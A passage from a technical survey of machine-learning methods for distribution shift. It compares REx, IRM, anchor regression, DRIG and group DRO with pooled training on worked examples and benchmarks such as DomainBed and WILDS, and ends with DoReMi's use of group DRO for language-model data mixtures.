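REx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs changes. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to guess whether an input is costly or cheap without any evidence about it. Guessing "costly" for a cheap input costs 2, and guessing "cheap" for a costly one costs 4. If costly inputs make up 10% of one training environment and 20% of the other, both pooled and robust training always guess "cheap", which costs 0.4 and 0.8 on average. In an environment with 90% costly inputs, the same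 policy costs 3.6. Guessing "costly" two-thirds of the time costs 1.33 whatever the mix, and it is the only policy with equal risks. (Their printed formula exchanges the two guesses, which does not affect the argument.)

The example has no spurious feature for IRM to remove. Making the risks equal more than triples the average loss in the first training environment.

Three variants of Colored MNIST tested V-REx and IRM on two kinds of change at once. In each variant, the link between colour and label still differed between the training environments, but so did either the share of low digits, the share of particular digits within each class, or the shade of each colour. The size of this second difference varied up to the point where the two environments had no inputs in common. V-REx had clearly higher test accuracy than IRM in all three variants.

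Both methods used the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRM on the original dataset, so the comparison was not designed to favour V-REx. Krueger and colleagues also tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was severe, no IRM setting beat random guessing, while 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of V-REx settings did in the three variants. Good settings for V-REx therefore exist, but they are so rare that a developer without test data would probably miss them.

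Another experiment used simulated robots. The agent observed a noisy version of the robot's state, plus clean copies of one or two of the state's components multiplied by a factor η. The copies were more informative than the noisy state, but η varied between environments. It was 1 and 2 in the two training environments and 3 in the test, so the test shift went beyond the training range in the same direction. V-REx outperformed both IRM and pooled training on two tasks, with settings chosen on a third.

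### Extrapolating the IRM penalty

Negative weights can also be applied to quantities other than risk. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove that the IRMv1 penalty is at most a constant times the total training risk, so a network that fits its training data closely has a small penalty whichever features it uses. They therefore apply the MM-REx and V-REx formulas to the environments' penalties to imitate a more varied set of environments.

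This requires changing the penalty, because IRMv1 averages the gradient over an environment and then squares it, and the result is not linear in the distribution. Yoshida and Slavakis instead square each example's gradient and then average. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets.

The new penalty is no longer zero for a correct but imperfect predictor. In the two-bit example, the invariant rule has an average gradient of zero, but its average squared gradient is 0.19 in every environment because the labels are noisy. Always predicting zero has no penalty, so a very large penalty weight favours this useless constant over the invariant rule.

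### Anchor regression

REx controls its reach through weights that have no direct physical meaning. In anchor regression, the corresponding parameter is the size of a shift. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use a variable A, the *anchor*, that influences the system from outside and that nothing in the system influences. It can be the label of the environment. For a linear predictor with coefficients b and error r = Y − Xᵀb, and with all variables centred at zero, the method minimises

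$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big].$$

When A is the environment label, the first term is the variance of the errors within environments. The second term measures how far the average error in each environment is from zero. The computation multiplies the distance of each environment's averages from the overall average by √γ, then runs ordinary least squares on the altered data. With γ = 4, for example, this puts the environments' averages twice as far apart.

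At γ = 1 the data are unchanged, so the method is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0 it removes the differences between environments before fitting. As γ grows without limit, it approaches *instrumental variables*, a method economists use to estimate causal effects from only the variation in X that comes from A. That limit is the causal effect if A influences Y only through X.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues work through an example with a hidden variable H:

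- H ← Gaussian(0, 1)
- X ← A + H + Gaussian(0, 1)
- Y ← X + 2H + Gaussian(0, 1)

A is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but least squares gives a slope of 1.67 because H raises both variables. For general γ, the slope is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table gives the risk when a constant t replaces A.

| γ | Slope | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 28.00 |
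| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 6.06 |
| No limit (instrumental variables) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

In this example, the best slope for a shift of size t is the anchor solution with γ = t². Setting γ = 5 therefore gives the lowest worst-case risk over all shifts up to √5, or about 2.2. The resulting slope remains better than the causal slope for shifts up to about 3.5, well beyond the guaranteed range.

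In the general theorem, the objective for any coefficients b also equals the worst risk over shifts in the directions in which A moves the system, up to about √γ times their typical size in training. Unlike the earlier causal results, the theorem holds even when A directly influences Y and the hidden variables.

Protecting against such shifts can move the estimate away from the causal effect. Suppose that A appears in the equation for H and not in the one for X. The slope is then 2.33 for γ = 1 and 2.71 for γ = 5, and it approaches 3 as γ grows. At a slope of 3, H no longer affects the error. When t = 5, the risk is 5 for that slope, 14 for least squares and 105 for the causal slope. Rothenhäusler and colleagues present a similar case, in which the causal slope does worse than least squares for shifts of every size.

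One can also check whether the solutions at γ = 0 and as γ goes to infinity agree. If they do, every value of γ in between gives the same coefficients. Under some further conditions, those coefficients are causal effects and no hidden variable distorts them.

Anchor regression can respond only to changes in averages. In the three-equation example, all variables average zero in both environments, so the second term is zero for every rule, and the method returns the pooled solution no matter how large γ is.

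### Using changes in variance

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the method to changes in variance. Their estimator, DRIG, minimises

$$\min_e R_e(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big[R_e(b) - \min_{e'} R_{e'}(b)\big],$$

with weights ω_e that sum to one. At γ = 0 it fits only the easiest environment, and at γ = 1 it is pooled training. If the environments differ only in their averages, and one of them serves as an unshifted reference, DRIG and anchor regression coincide.

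For two equally weighted environments, this is also the MM-REx objective, with γ = 2(1 + |λ_min|). Group DRO (λ_min = 0) corresponds to γ = 2, and λ_min = −3, which removed X₂ from the two-bit rule, corresponds to γ = 8. With more environments the two objectives differ, because MM-REx gives extra weight to the hardest environment, while DRIG takes weight away from the easiest.

What DRIG adds to REx is an exact account of the shifts it covers. It assumes linear structural equations that stay the same everywhere, apart from their noise terms, and a reference environment in which the noise is smallest in every direction. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG then minimises the worst risk over all noise whose second moments do not exceed those of the reference plus γ times the average excess in the training environments. (The second moment of a variable is the average of its square, which counts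 both its mean and its variance.)

One of their examples shows how much anchor regression can miss. In the second training environment, X receives an extra shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so the shift's second moment is 1.25, of which the mean contributes only 0.25. At γ = 5, DRIG covers shifts in X with a second moment up to 3.125, and anchor regression covers up to 1.125. Group DRO covers up to 1.25 and has no parameter to extend this. For a much larger shift, with a second moment of 12.5, the risks are 1.08 for DRIG, 1.44 for group DRO and 1.51 for anchor regression, compared with 1 for the causal rule. With no shift, the order reverses, and DRIG's risk of 0.89 is the highest of the three, though still below the causal rule's.

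Like REx, DRIG can fail when the noise in Y changes between environments. In the three-equation example, it finds the best rule for s = 10 + 5γ, so a large γ again leads to a rule that uses only X₂. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG's rule approaches the causal rule as γ grows if the interventions reach all the inputs but neither Y nor any hidden variable. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the changing noise in Y is an intervention on Y.

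Shen and colleagues also tested DRIG on measurements of gene activity in single human cells, predicting one gene from nine others. The training data were 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten environments, in each of which experimenters had perturbed one of these ten genes. In each test environment, the perturbed gene was outside the ten. DRIG's worst error fell as γ rose, levelled off at about γ = 5, and was lower than that of anchor regression or group DRO. The comparison provides little evidence about ordinary shifts, because Shen and colleagues had picked the 50 test environments on which least squares fitted to unperturbed cells did worst.

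In a second test, they predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients in a Boston hospital from data on 784 patients in other US hospitals. DRIG again had the lowest error, while anchor regression and group DRO did not improve on pooled training. This result is mildly encouraging because the reference assumption did not hold there, but the test set had only 67 patients.

Training data cannot determine γ, because γ describes shifts that have not happened yet. Shen and colleagues rely on knowledge of the field to choose it, unless some data from the test environment are available. Even unlabelled inputs help, since one can choose γ and the weights so that the extrapolated second moments match those of the new inputs.

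### Choosing a probability instead of a size

People may find it easier to say how often a model is allowed to fail than how large a shift it should handle. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) treats environments as random draws from some distribution and minimises the α-quantile of the risk across them. The risk in a newly drawn environment then stays below that quantile with probability α. Setting α = 1 means minimising the worst-case risk, as Robey (2024) explains in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

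In the two-bit example, suppose b is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.4. The three-quarters quantile of b is 0.3, so minimising the three-quarters quantile of the risk gives the same rule as MM-REx with a limit of −1. That rule's risk stays below 0.328 in three environments out of four.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, anchor regression also minimises a quantile of the risk across values of the anchor, even without a causal model. Least squares minimises the 68% quantile, anchor regression with γ = 3.84 the 95% quantile, and anchor regression with γ = 5 roughly the 97.5% quantile.

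The distribution of environments is hard to know. Two training risks contain almost no information about its upper tail, so one has to assume a shape. If the risks follow a normal distribution, the quantile is their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which penalises unequal risks much as V-REx does. Applied to b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, with the standard deviation of just these two values, the 95% level covers b only up to 0.23. Covering b = 0.5 would require a level that excludes fewer than one environment in 700 billion. The assumed shape therefore makes a reversal of the colours practically impossible, although Colored MNIST tests such a reversal.

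### Shifts in directions that training does not contain

All these methods enlarge the differences between training environments, so they have nothing to enlarge in a direction where the environments agree. The data may then only partly determine the worst-case risk.

A small example shows what is lost. Let H and all noise terms have variance 1, and let X equal H plus noise. Two different processes then give X and Y the same joint distribution:

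- Y equals X + H plus noise.
- Y equals 2X − H plus noise.

Least squares finds a slope of 1.5 in both processes. If someone later shifts X by t, the ideal slope for large shifts is 1 in the first process and 2 in the second. A learner who knew which process generated the data could keep the risk at 2 for any t. A learner who does not know can do no better in the worst case than a slope of 1.5, which has a risk of 1.5 + 0.25t², or 26.5 at t = 10. At that same shift, using a slope of 1 when the data come from the second process would give a risk of 102.

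One training environment with a shifted X would be enough to tell the two processes apart. When there are many inputs, the training environments typically shift them in some directions and not others. Shen and colleagues point out that with two environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two directions, however many variables the interventions affected. DRIG can protect against shifts in all directions, but only if the interventions changed every variable.

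### An online game

In their work on online learning, Rosenfeld and colleagues ask how hard extrapolation is in principle. They first note that the closed form of MM-REx is a fixed combination of the worst risk and the average risk, so the adversary still chooses from a finite list, as in group DRO. Analyzing a single round therefore does not explain why extrapolation should be any harder than interpolation.

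They replace it with a game of many rounds. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, and an adversary then chooses weights on a fixed set of environments. The learner incurs the weighted risk, sees the result and may choose a new predictor. After T rounds, *regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. This differs from the regret in one environment that some robust methods minimise. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed predictor.

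If the adversary can use only mixtures, and every risk is strongly convex (curved upwards at least as much as some fixed bowl), the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee grows like log T. Pooled training on all the environments seen so far achieves this rate. The rate is the same against an adversary who can choose any strongly convex function, and it surprised Rosenfeld and colleagues that knowing the environments in advance helps the learner so little. Similarity between the environments does help, because it limits how steep the adversary can make the loss.

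Negative weights make the game much harder because the difference of two convex functions may not be convex. In one example, the risks for a single parameter β are β² and β⁴ + 0.5β². Weights of 2 and −1 give 1.5β² − β⁴, which has a local minimum at zero but falls without limit for large β. The adversary uses this function whenever the learner plays a β between −1 and 1, and β² otherwise. The best fixed β in hindsight is either zero or much further from zero, and the learner's regret is at least half a unit per round. No algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds against an adversary that reacts this way.

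If the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, the best possible regret grows as √T. A variant of pooled training that adds a random linear term to the total risk before minimising it achieves this rate. However, it requires a procedure that can minimise functions with many local minima. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that achieving any regret that grows more slowly than T is NP-hard. An efficient method would also closely approximate the largest set of points in a network with no two connected, a problem known to be hard.

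So extrapolation is far harder to compute, but its regret is only moderately higher. Ignoring constants, total regret after 10,000 rounds is about 9 in the first game and 100 in the second, or 0.0009 and 0.01 per round. In both games, no method achieves a better rate than pooled training or its noisy variant.

This supports pooled training less than it may appear to, because one bad round among many still counts as a success in the game. Suppose the two-bit environments with b = 0.1 and b = 0.2 come first, followed by one with b = 0.9. The pooled model is wrong 90% of the time in the third round. After retraining on all three environments, where X₂ is wrong 40% of the time on average, it follows X₁ from then on. A hospital that installed the model before such a shift and could not retrain it would keep the 90% error rate.

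The hardness result is also a worst-case result. In the two-bit and three-equation examples, the extrapolated risks stay bowl-shaped over the ranges used above, so the solutions are easy to compute. DRIG's reference assumption guarantees this shape for any γ of at least 1, because DRIG subtracts only the least curved risk.

Reweighting is only one model of extrapolation. In the three-equation example, no weights on the two training environments produce a world in which Y varies but X₂ is unrelated to it. Weights of 2 and −1 remove the relationship only because they correspond to s = 0, where Y is constant. The game therefore doesn't include the intervention that ruins the robust rule, however negative the weights may be. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their theorems. Pooled training is optimal in the game but often fails in practice, so they suspect that reweighting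 is a poor general model of the shifts that cause those failures.

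## Does either approach beat pooled training on real data?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, software that trains and tests domain generalisation methods under identical conditions. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, and some did not say whether they had used the test data to make that choice. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned pooled training as carefully as its competitors, none of the competitors reliably beat it.

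### DomainBed

The testbed has seven image datasets with three to six environments each. In PACS, the environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. In Terra Incognita, they are the locations of wildlife cameras. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz test on each environment in turn after training on the others. A sketch is not a blend of photographs and cartoons, so nearly all of these tests lie outside the convex hull of the training environments.

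Every method also needs a rule for choosing its settings, such as the strength of a penalty. They compare three rules:

1. Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from the training environments.
2. Leave out each training environment in turn, choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted environments, and retrain on all of them.
3. Choose the model with the highest accuracy on examples from the test environment, after looking only once at each of 20 random settings.

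They don't regard the third rule as a valid benchmark, because a real developer has no access to the test environment. But the rule does help separate failures of training from failures of model selection.

The final version of the study, from 2021, covers 14 methods and 58,000 trained models. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent under the first rule. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across environments, had the highest average of all 14.

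| Dataset | Pooled | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.9 | 86.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 43.2 | 47.6 | 46.4 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.3 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
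| Average | 66.6 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

Most of these differences are too small to rank the methods. In the 2020 version of the study, pooled training scored 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on OfficeHome, and IRM scored 84.4% and 66.6%. V-REx scored 85.8% and 66.7% under the same protocol. On PACS, V-REx is slightly ahead of pooled training in one set of results and slightly behind in the other, with standard errors of about half a point.

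DomainNet is the exception. It has 345 classes, and group DRO, IRM and V-REx all lose about seven points there.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats pooled training by more than one point under any selection rule. In their table, however, CORAL leads by 1.8 points under the second rule, though they report that no improvement was statistically significant. They also note that many of the methods become pooled training with their penalty set to zero, which makes a tie more likely.

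The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of pooled training by 3.7 points. That average includes two MNIST datasets where the network stayed the same, and the gain on the other five datasets was about five points.

### Why IRM scores 52% on Colored MNIST

Only one of DomainBed's three tests on Colored MNIST reverses the colours, so IRM's 52% on DomainBed can't be compared directly with its original 66.9%. The table shows what to expect from each test.

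| Colour matches label in the test environment | Colour matches label in the two training environments | Better feature on the training data | Test accuracy of that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% and 10% | Shape | 75% |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | Shape | 75% |
| 10% | 90% and 80% | Colour | 10% |

The last column averages 53.3%, close to the result of every method in the table above. In the first two rows, the training environments lie on opposite sides of 50%, so pooled training is enough to learn shape. The second row is also an interpolation, because the 80% environment has the same distribution as a 7:1 mixture of the other two.

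Only the third row can distinguish the methods. In that row, choosing a network by its accuracy on the training environments favours one that relies on colour.

Under the third rule, which uses the test environment, IRM reaches 67.7%, V-REx 67.0%, group DRO 61.1% and pooled training 57.8%. IRM's training therefore has an advantage that does not appear under the first rule.

Results are even worse under the second rule, at 40.3% for IRM and 36.7% for pooled training. The rule leaves only one environment to train on during validation, so IRM has nothing to compare. When the omitted environment reverses the colours, a network that follows colour is right 10% or 20% of the time, while one that has learned nothing scores higher, at 50%. The rule then favours settings under which the network barely learns. Guessing in the first two tests and following colour in the third would give (50 + 50 + 10)/3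 = 36.7%, the same as the figure for pooled training.

Pooled training has the highest average on the other datasets, and selection doesn't explain this. If we leave out the two MNIST datasets and average the results under the third rule, pooled training scores 65.0%, group DRO 63.3%, V-REx 62.5% and IRM 60.6%. If we also leave out DomainNet, the figures are 70.9%, 70.8%, 70.6% and 68.7%. Even a developer who could choose settings by looking at the test environment would have gained nothing, on average, from the penalties.

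### New domains and new proportions

DomainBed tests only new environments. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets from actual applications and distinguishes domain generalisation, for example to new hospitals or camera locations, from *subpopulation shift*, where the test data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions. The score under subpopulation shift is usually the accuracy on the worst group. Some *WILDS* datasets combine the two problems.

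Subpopulation shift is interpolation if the groups themselves stay the same, while domain generalisation is usually extrapolation.

The distinction between subpopulation shift and new environments explains much of the disagreement over whether group DRO works. CivilComments, the WILDS dataset of toxic comments, tests subpopulation shift, as do Waterbirds and CelebA. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on all three in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. In DomainBed, where the test environments are new, group DRO's average accuracy is 1.8 points below that of pooled training.

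### Causal features on tabular data

Networks trained on images have to find the invariant features themselves, so a failure could mean that they didn't find them. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) avoided this problem by choosing the causal features by hand. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, in which every column of the data has a readable meaning, and consulted the research literature on each task.

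They label a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The larger set of *arguably causal* features also includes those where causation is merely plausible or might run both ways. In the diabetes prediction task, where the domains are racial groups, 4 of the 25 features count as causal and 17 as arguably causal. Education and former smoking are causal. Obesity is arguably causal because treating diabetes with insulin can also increase weight. High blood pressure is *anti-causal*, an effect of diabetes.

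For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a wide range of models, from boosted decision trees to neural networks. They chose settings by accuracy on validation data from the training domains and tested on a new domain. The main runs produced about 42,000 models, and these were the results:

- In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the best accuracy in both the training domains and the new domain, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal features came second and the causal features last.
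- In 7 tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less between domains with all features than with the causal ones.
- In 7 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label.
- In all 5 tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones raised accuracy in the new domain. Used alone, they did extremely badly there in 2 of the 5.

Eight tasks had enough training domains to run IRM, REx and similar methods on all the features. None of these methods improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks where it was tried.

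The comparison is somewhat unfair to the theory, because the worst-case guarantee for causal features requires all the causes of Y, and the conservative selection leaves many of them out. In one hospital task it keeps 5 of 7,491 columns. The arguably causal sets partly address this objection, since they are much larger and still never beat the full set. Nastl and Hardt also removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. The only sets that beat the full set came from a task about predicting pupils' answers, where leaving out the tested skill improved accuracy in the new domain. The tested skill is almost certainly a cause of Y, so this exception doesn't support selecting causal features.

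They doubt that the theorems' assumptions hold in data like these, though they don't dispute the theorems themselves. They mention that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but much less in California. In that case the causal relationship itself changes between environments, so an invariant predictor has no fixed relationship to learn.

They also offer a possible explanation for the success of using all features. They observe that the best classifier is the same in every domain if the domains are positive reweightings of one another. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, but not if they also depend on the label. For example, the two-bit environments with b = 0.1 and b = 0.9 are positive reweightings of each other, but the best classifier follows X₂ in one and the opposite of X₂ in the other.

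### How a non-causal feature can help in a new domain

Another explanation, from *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), is that pooled training with all features succeeds because of hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the target Y, and whose distribution differs between environments. A feature that neither causes Y nor results from it can carry information about such a variable.

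Let Y equal X + U plus noise, where U is unobserved, and let W equal U plus noise. W has no effect on Y. X is independent of U, all variances are 1, and U has mean zero in training and mean m in a new environment. The causal rule predicts X and has a risk of 2 + m². Least squares with both features predicts X + 0.5W and has a risk of 1.5 + 0.25m². Its risk is lower at every m and rises more slowly as m moves away from zero, because the 0.5W term accounts for half of the shift in U. This advantage can disappear if W is corrupted. If W is stuck at 10 and m is zero, least squares has a risk of 27, compared with 2 for the causal rule.

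In a social dataset, W could be wealth, location or insurance status. The causal argument guards against interventions that make such a feature independent of all the other variables, and these seem rare in surveys and hospital records. But a hospital can cause one by changing its clinical information system, which Nastl and Hardt name as one of two cases where causal methods might be useful.

In results presented at ICLR 2026, Reddy and colleagues compared methods by feature set, using Nastl and Hardt's categories. The table gives percentage accuracy on new domains.

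| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The gain comes almost entirely from moving beyond the strictly causal features. Adding the remaining features makes little difference and slightly lowers accuracy for three of the five methods. Group DRO is about as good as the ordinary network, but IRM and V-REx are far behind. With all features, IRM loses 6.3 points between the training domains and the new ones, compared with 8.2 for boosted trees, but only because it was already 14 points worse in the training domains.

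### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Defenders of invariance can reply that most of these tests don't penalize a model for relying on spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On most popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the test environment, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a benchmark with this pattern can't measure the benefit of removing spurious correlations. If relying on those correlations hurt test accuracy, the models that relied on them most would be more accurate in training but less accurate in the test environment.

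The two-bit example supports the argument. If a classifier follows colour on a share q of the inputs and shape on the rest, its average training accuracy is 75 + 10q per cent. In a test environment where colour matches the label 78% of the time, its accuracy is 75 + 3q per cent. The spurious correlation has weakened from 85% to 78%, but the classifier that relies on it most is still the most accurate in both training and test. Relying on colour reduces test accuracy only when colour matches the label less than 75% of the time.

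Pooled training can therefore do well on a benchmark that contains a real shift in a spurious correlation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* distinguishes datasets in a similar way. Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have simple spurious signals that shift strongly, which favours methods that use group labels or match statistics across environments. The shifts in DomainBed's photographs are subtler and involve many features at once.

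The reply explains why a method that removes spurious features gains nothing on most benchmarks, but it doesn't make the method useful to someone whose data resemble those benchmarks. Nastl and Hardt did not design their 16 tasks to favor pooled training, and they found no case where causal features did better. They conclude that those who propose causal methods bear the burden of producing real datasets on which the methods succeed.

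Testing only on datasets where training and test accuracy move in opposite directions can't settle whether either approach beats pooled training, because pooled training fails on such datasets almost by construction. These datasets are suitable for comparing remedies, but not for estimating how often the problem occurs.

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) accept that pooled training often wins on realistic benchmarks and give two reasons that don't depend on the benchmarks being flawed. First, the training environments usually don't determine which features are invariant. Second, even when they do, a predictor restricted to those features may be weak in the environment where it will be used.

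Harmful spurious correlations persist in large models trained on varied data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models with questions about images built around such correlations, and the best model at the time scored 37.9%. The benchmark did not compare robust learning with invariant prediction.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains over pooled training on three older spurious-correlation datasets: 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. But its robust method trains with a few unlabelled examples from the test environment, which group DRO and IRM do not use. Some competing methods did worse than pooled training. Methods that align the overall distribution of inputs did badly, probably because they aligned the backgrounds and colours.

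In October 2025, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues) still reported that no current domain generalisation algorithm had shown a significant improvement over pooled training, based on earlier comparisons rather than a new one. The paper itself tests ten existing methods for predicting, from unlabelled data, how well a trained model will do in a new environment. These methods worked well when the shift was an artificial corruption such as added noise, but generally failed on natural shifts.

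### Modelling the environment instead of removing it

Invariant prediction assumes that the environment affects the label only through the right features. Hospitals that use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia violate this assumption. Two identical X-rays can receive different labels at different hospitals, and no representation of the image removes this dependence on the hospital.

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, propose to include the environment in the model and then average over it. A neural network turns the input into features f(x), and every environment e adds its own number γ_e, called a random intercept:

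$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, \gamma_e] = g\big(\beta^\top f(x) + \gamma_e\big), \qquad \gamma_e \sim \text{Gaussian}(0, \sigma^2)$$

For yes-or-no labels, g converts the sum into a probability. Training estimates the network, β and σ² together, so the intercepts can absorb differences between environments that the features don't explain. In a new environment γ_e is unknown, so the model averages its prediction over the Gaussian. The method aims for low average risk over environments from the same population. It doesn't guarantee worst-case performance over mixtures or protect against arbitrary interventions.

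Slavutsky and Blei also work out when it pays to keep information that depends on the environment. Write I(a; b | c) for the amount of information that b adds about a once c is known. The information about Y that a representation f loses is

$$I(Y; X \mid f) = I(Y; e \mid f) + I(Y; X \mid e, f) - I(Y; e \mid X).$$

The first term on the right is the dependence on the environment that remains after conditioning on f, and invariant methods try to reduce it to zero. The second is information that f discards and that would help even if the environment were known. The last term is the same for every representation, so invariance is the worse choice when reducing the first term increases the second by a larger amount.

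One of their simulations illustrates the trade-off if we set every variance to 1. A number e describes the environment, the inputs are c = e + noise and s = e + noise, and Y = c + e + noise. Of the two inputs, only c affects Y. The rule that uses c's direct effect predicts Y as c, and its risk in environment e is 1 + e², which averages 2 across environments. The best rule with both inputs predicts Y as c + (c + s)/3, where (c + s)/3 is an estimate of e. Its risk is 1.22 + 0.11e², which averages 1.33.

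The causal rule has lower risk only when e is between −0.5 and 0.5, in the most ordinary environments. In unusual ones, the rule that keeps s has lower risk. Interventions on s itself favor the causal rule. If s is stuck at 10 in an environment with e = 0, the rule that keeps s has a risk of about 12, and the causal rule has a risk of 1.

Slavutsky and Blei predicted whether molecules are active in four laboratory assays. Each environment was a group of molecules with the same core structure, and the test molecules had new core structures. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the reported spread.

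| Assay | Pooled | IRM | V-REx | Random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 81.0 ± 18.8 | 86.2 ± 7.0 | 80.6 ± 16.3 | 90.8 ± 0.7 |
| 686979 | 79.0 ± 3.6 | 72.1 ± 15.1 | 72.1 ± 15.8 | 82.8 ± 0.0 |
| 504332 | 64.9 ± 25.2 | 65.3 ± 18.6 | 66.3 ± 23.1 | 86.6 ± 0.0 |
| 686978 | 65.4 ± 20.4 | 72.7 ± 3.0 | 69.3 ± 7.9 | 77.1 ± 0.2 |

The random-intercept model leads on all four assays, but I would not read much into the size of its lead. Always predicting the more common label would also give the same accuracy in every run. If that happened on assay 504332, 13.4% of the test molecules would be active, and a constant forecast of 13.4% would have a mean squared error of 0.116, slightly lower than the model's 0.120.

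The model also had the highest accuracy on Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset for detecting tumour tissue in slides from new hospitals. On a variant of Colored MNIST, it came closest to the best possible predictor both when colour had no effect on the label and when colour had an effect that reversed in the test. Slavutsky and Blei did not include group DRO in any of these comparisons. With enough environments, pooled training under the same loss would estimate the same average relationship, so the model's lead over pooled training must come from having few environments or from the form of the model.

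### A few labelled examples from the new environment

The case for causal knowledge is stronger when some data from the new environment is labelled. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with plenty of training data and n labelled examples from the target environment. Causal knowledge supplies a list of feature sets that may be invariant. In their skin cancer example, one set contains only the causes of the disease, and a second adds a symptom whose relationship with the disease may differ between two groups of patients. The learner trains one predictor per set on the training data and uses the new labels to choose among them.

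The number of labeled examples needed depends on the margin Δ, the difference between the target risks of the best candidate and the others. Kostin and colleagues prove that about log(number of candidates)/Δ examples are enough for their procedure, as long as the training data are sufficient and the inputs haven't shifted too far. Ordinary cross-validation may need about 1/Δ². For a margin of 0.01, ignoring constants, their procedure would need about 100 labels and cross-validation about 10,000.

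With fewer than about 1/Δ labels, no algorithm can reliably match the better of two candidates, even with unlimited training data. Larger shifts produce larger margins in linear causal models, so causal knowledge helps most when the environment has changed a lot.

Learning a linear rule with d features from the target data alone takes on the order of d/ε labelled examples to come within ε of the best risk. With a good list of candidates and a large enough margin, on the order of d examples are enough. For 50 features and ε = 0.01, this means roughly 50 labels instead of 5,000, ignoring constants.

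### Language models

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO to set the proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources in a language model's training data. The method first trains a small reference model on default proportions. It then trains a second small model with group DRO, counting only the amount by which the loss on each source exceeds the reference model's loss, which is the baseline r_e in the robust objective. The average source weights from this second run become the proportions for training a much larger model in the ordinary way.

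On the Pile, a public collection of text, the larger model's average accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples was 6.5 points higher than with the default proportions. It reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. It also predicted text from every source better, including sources whose share had shrunk. This improvement in prediction is a result inside the hull, because it was measured on new text from the training sources. Group DRO's guarantee does not cover the tasks, which lie outside the hull.

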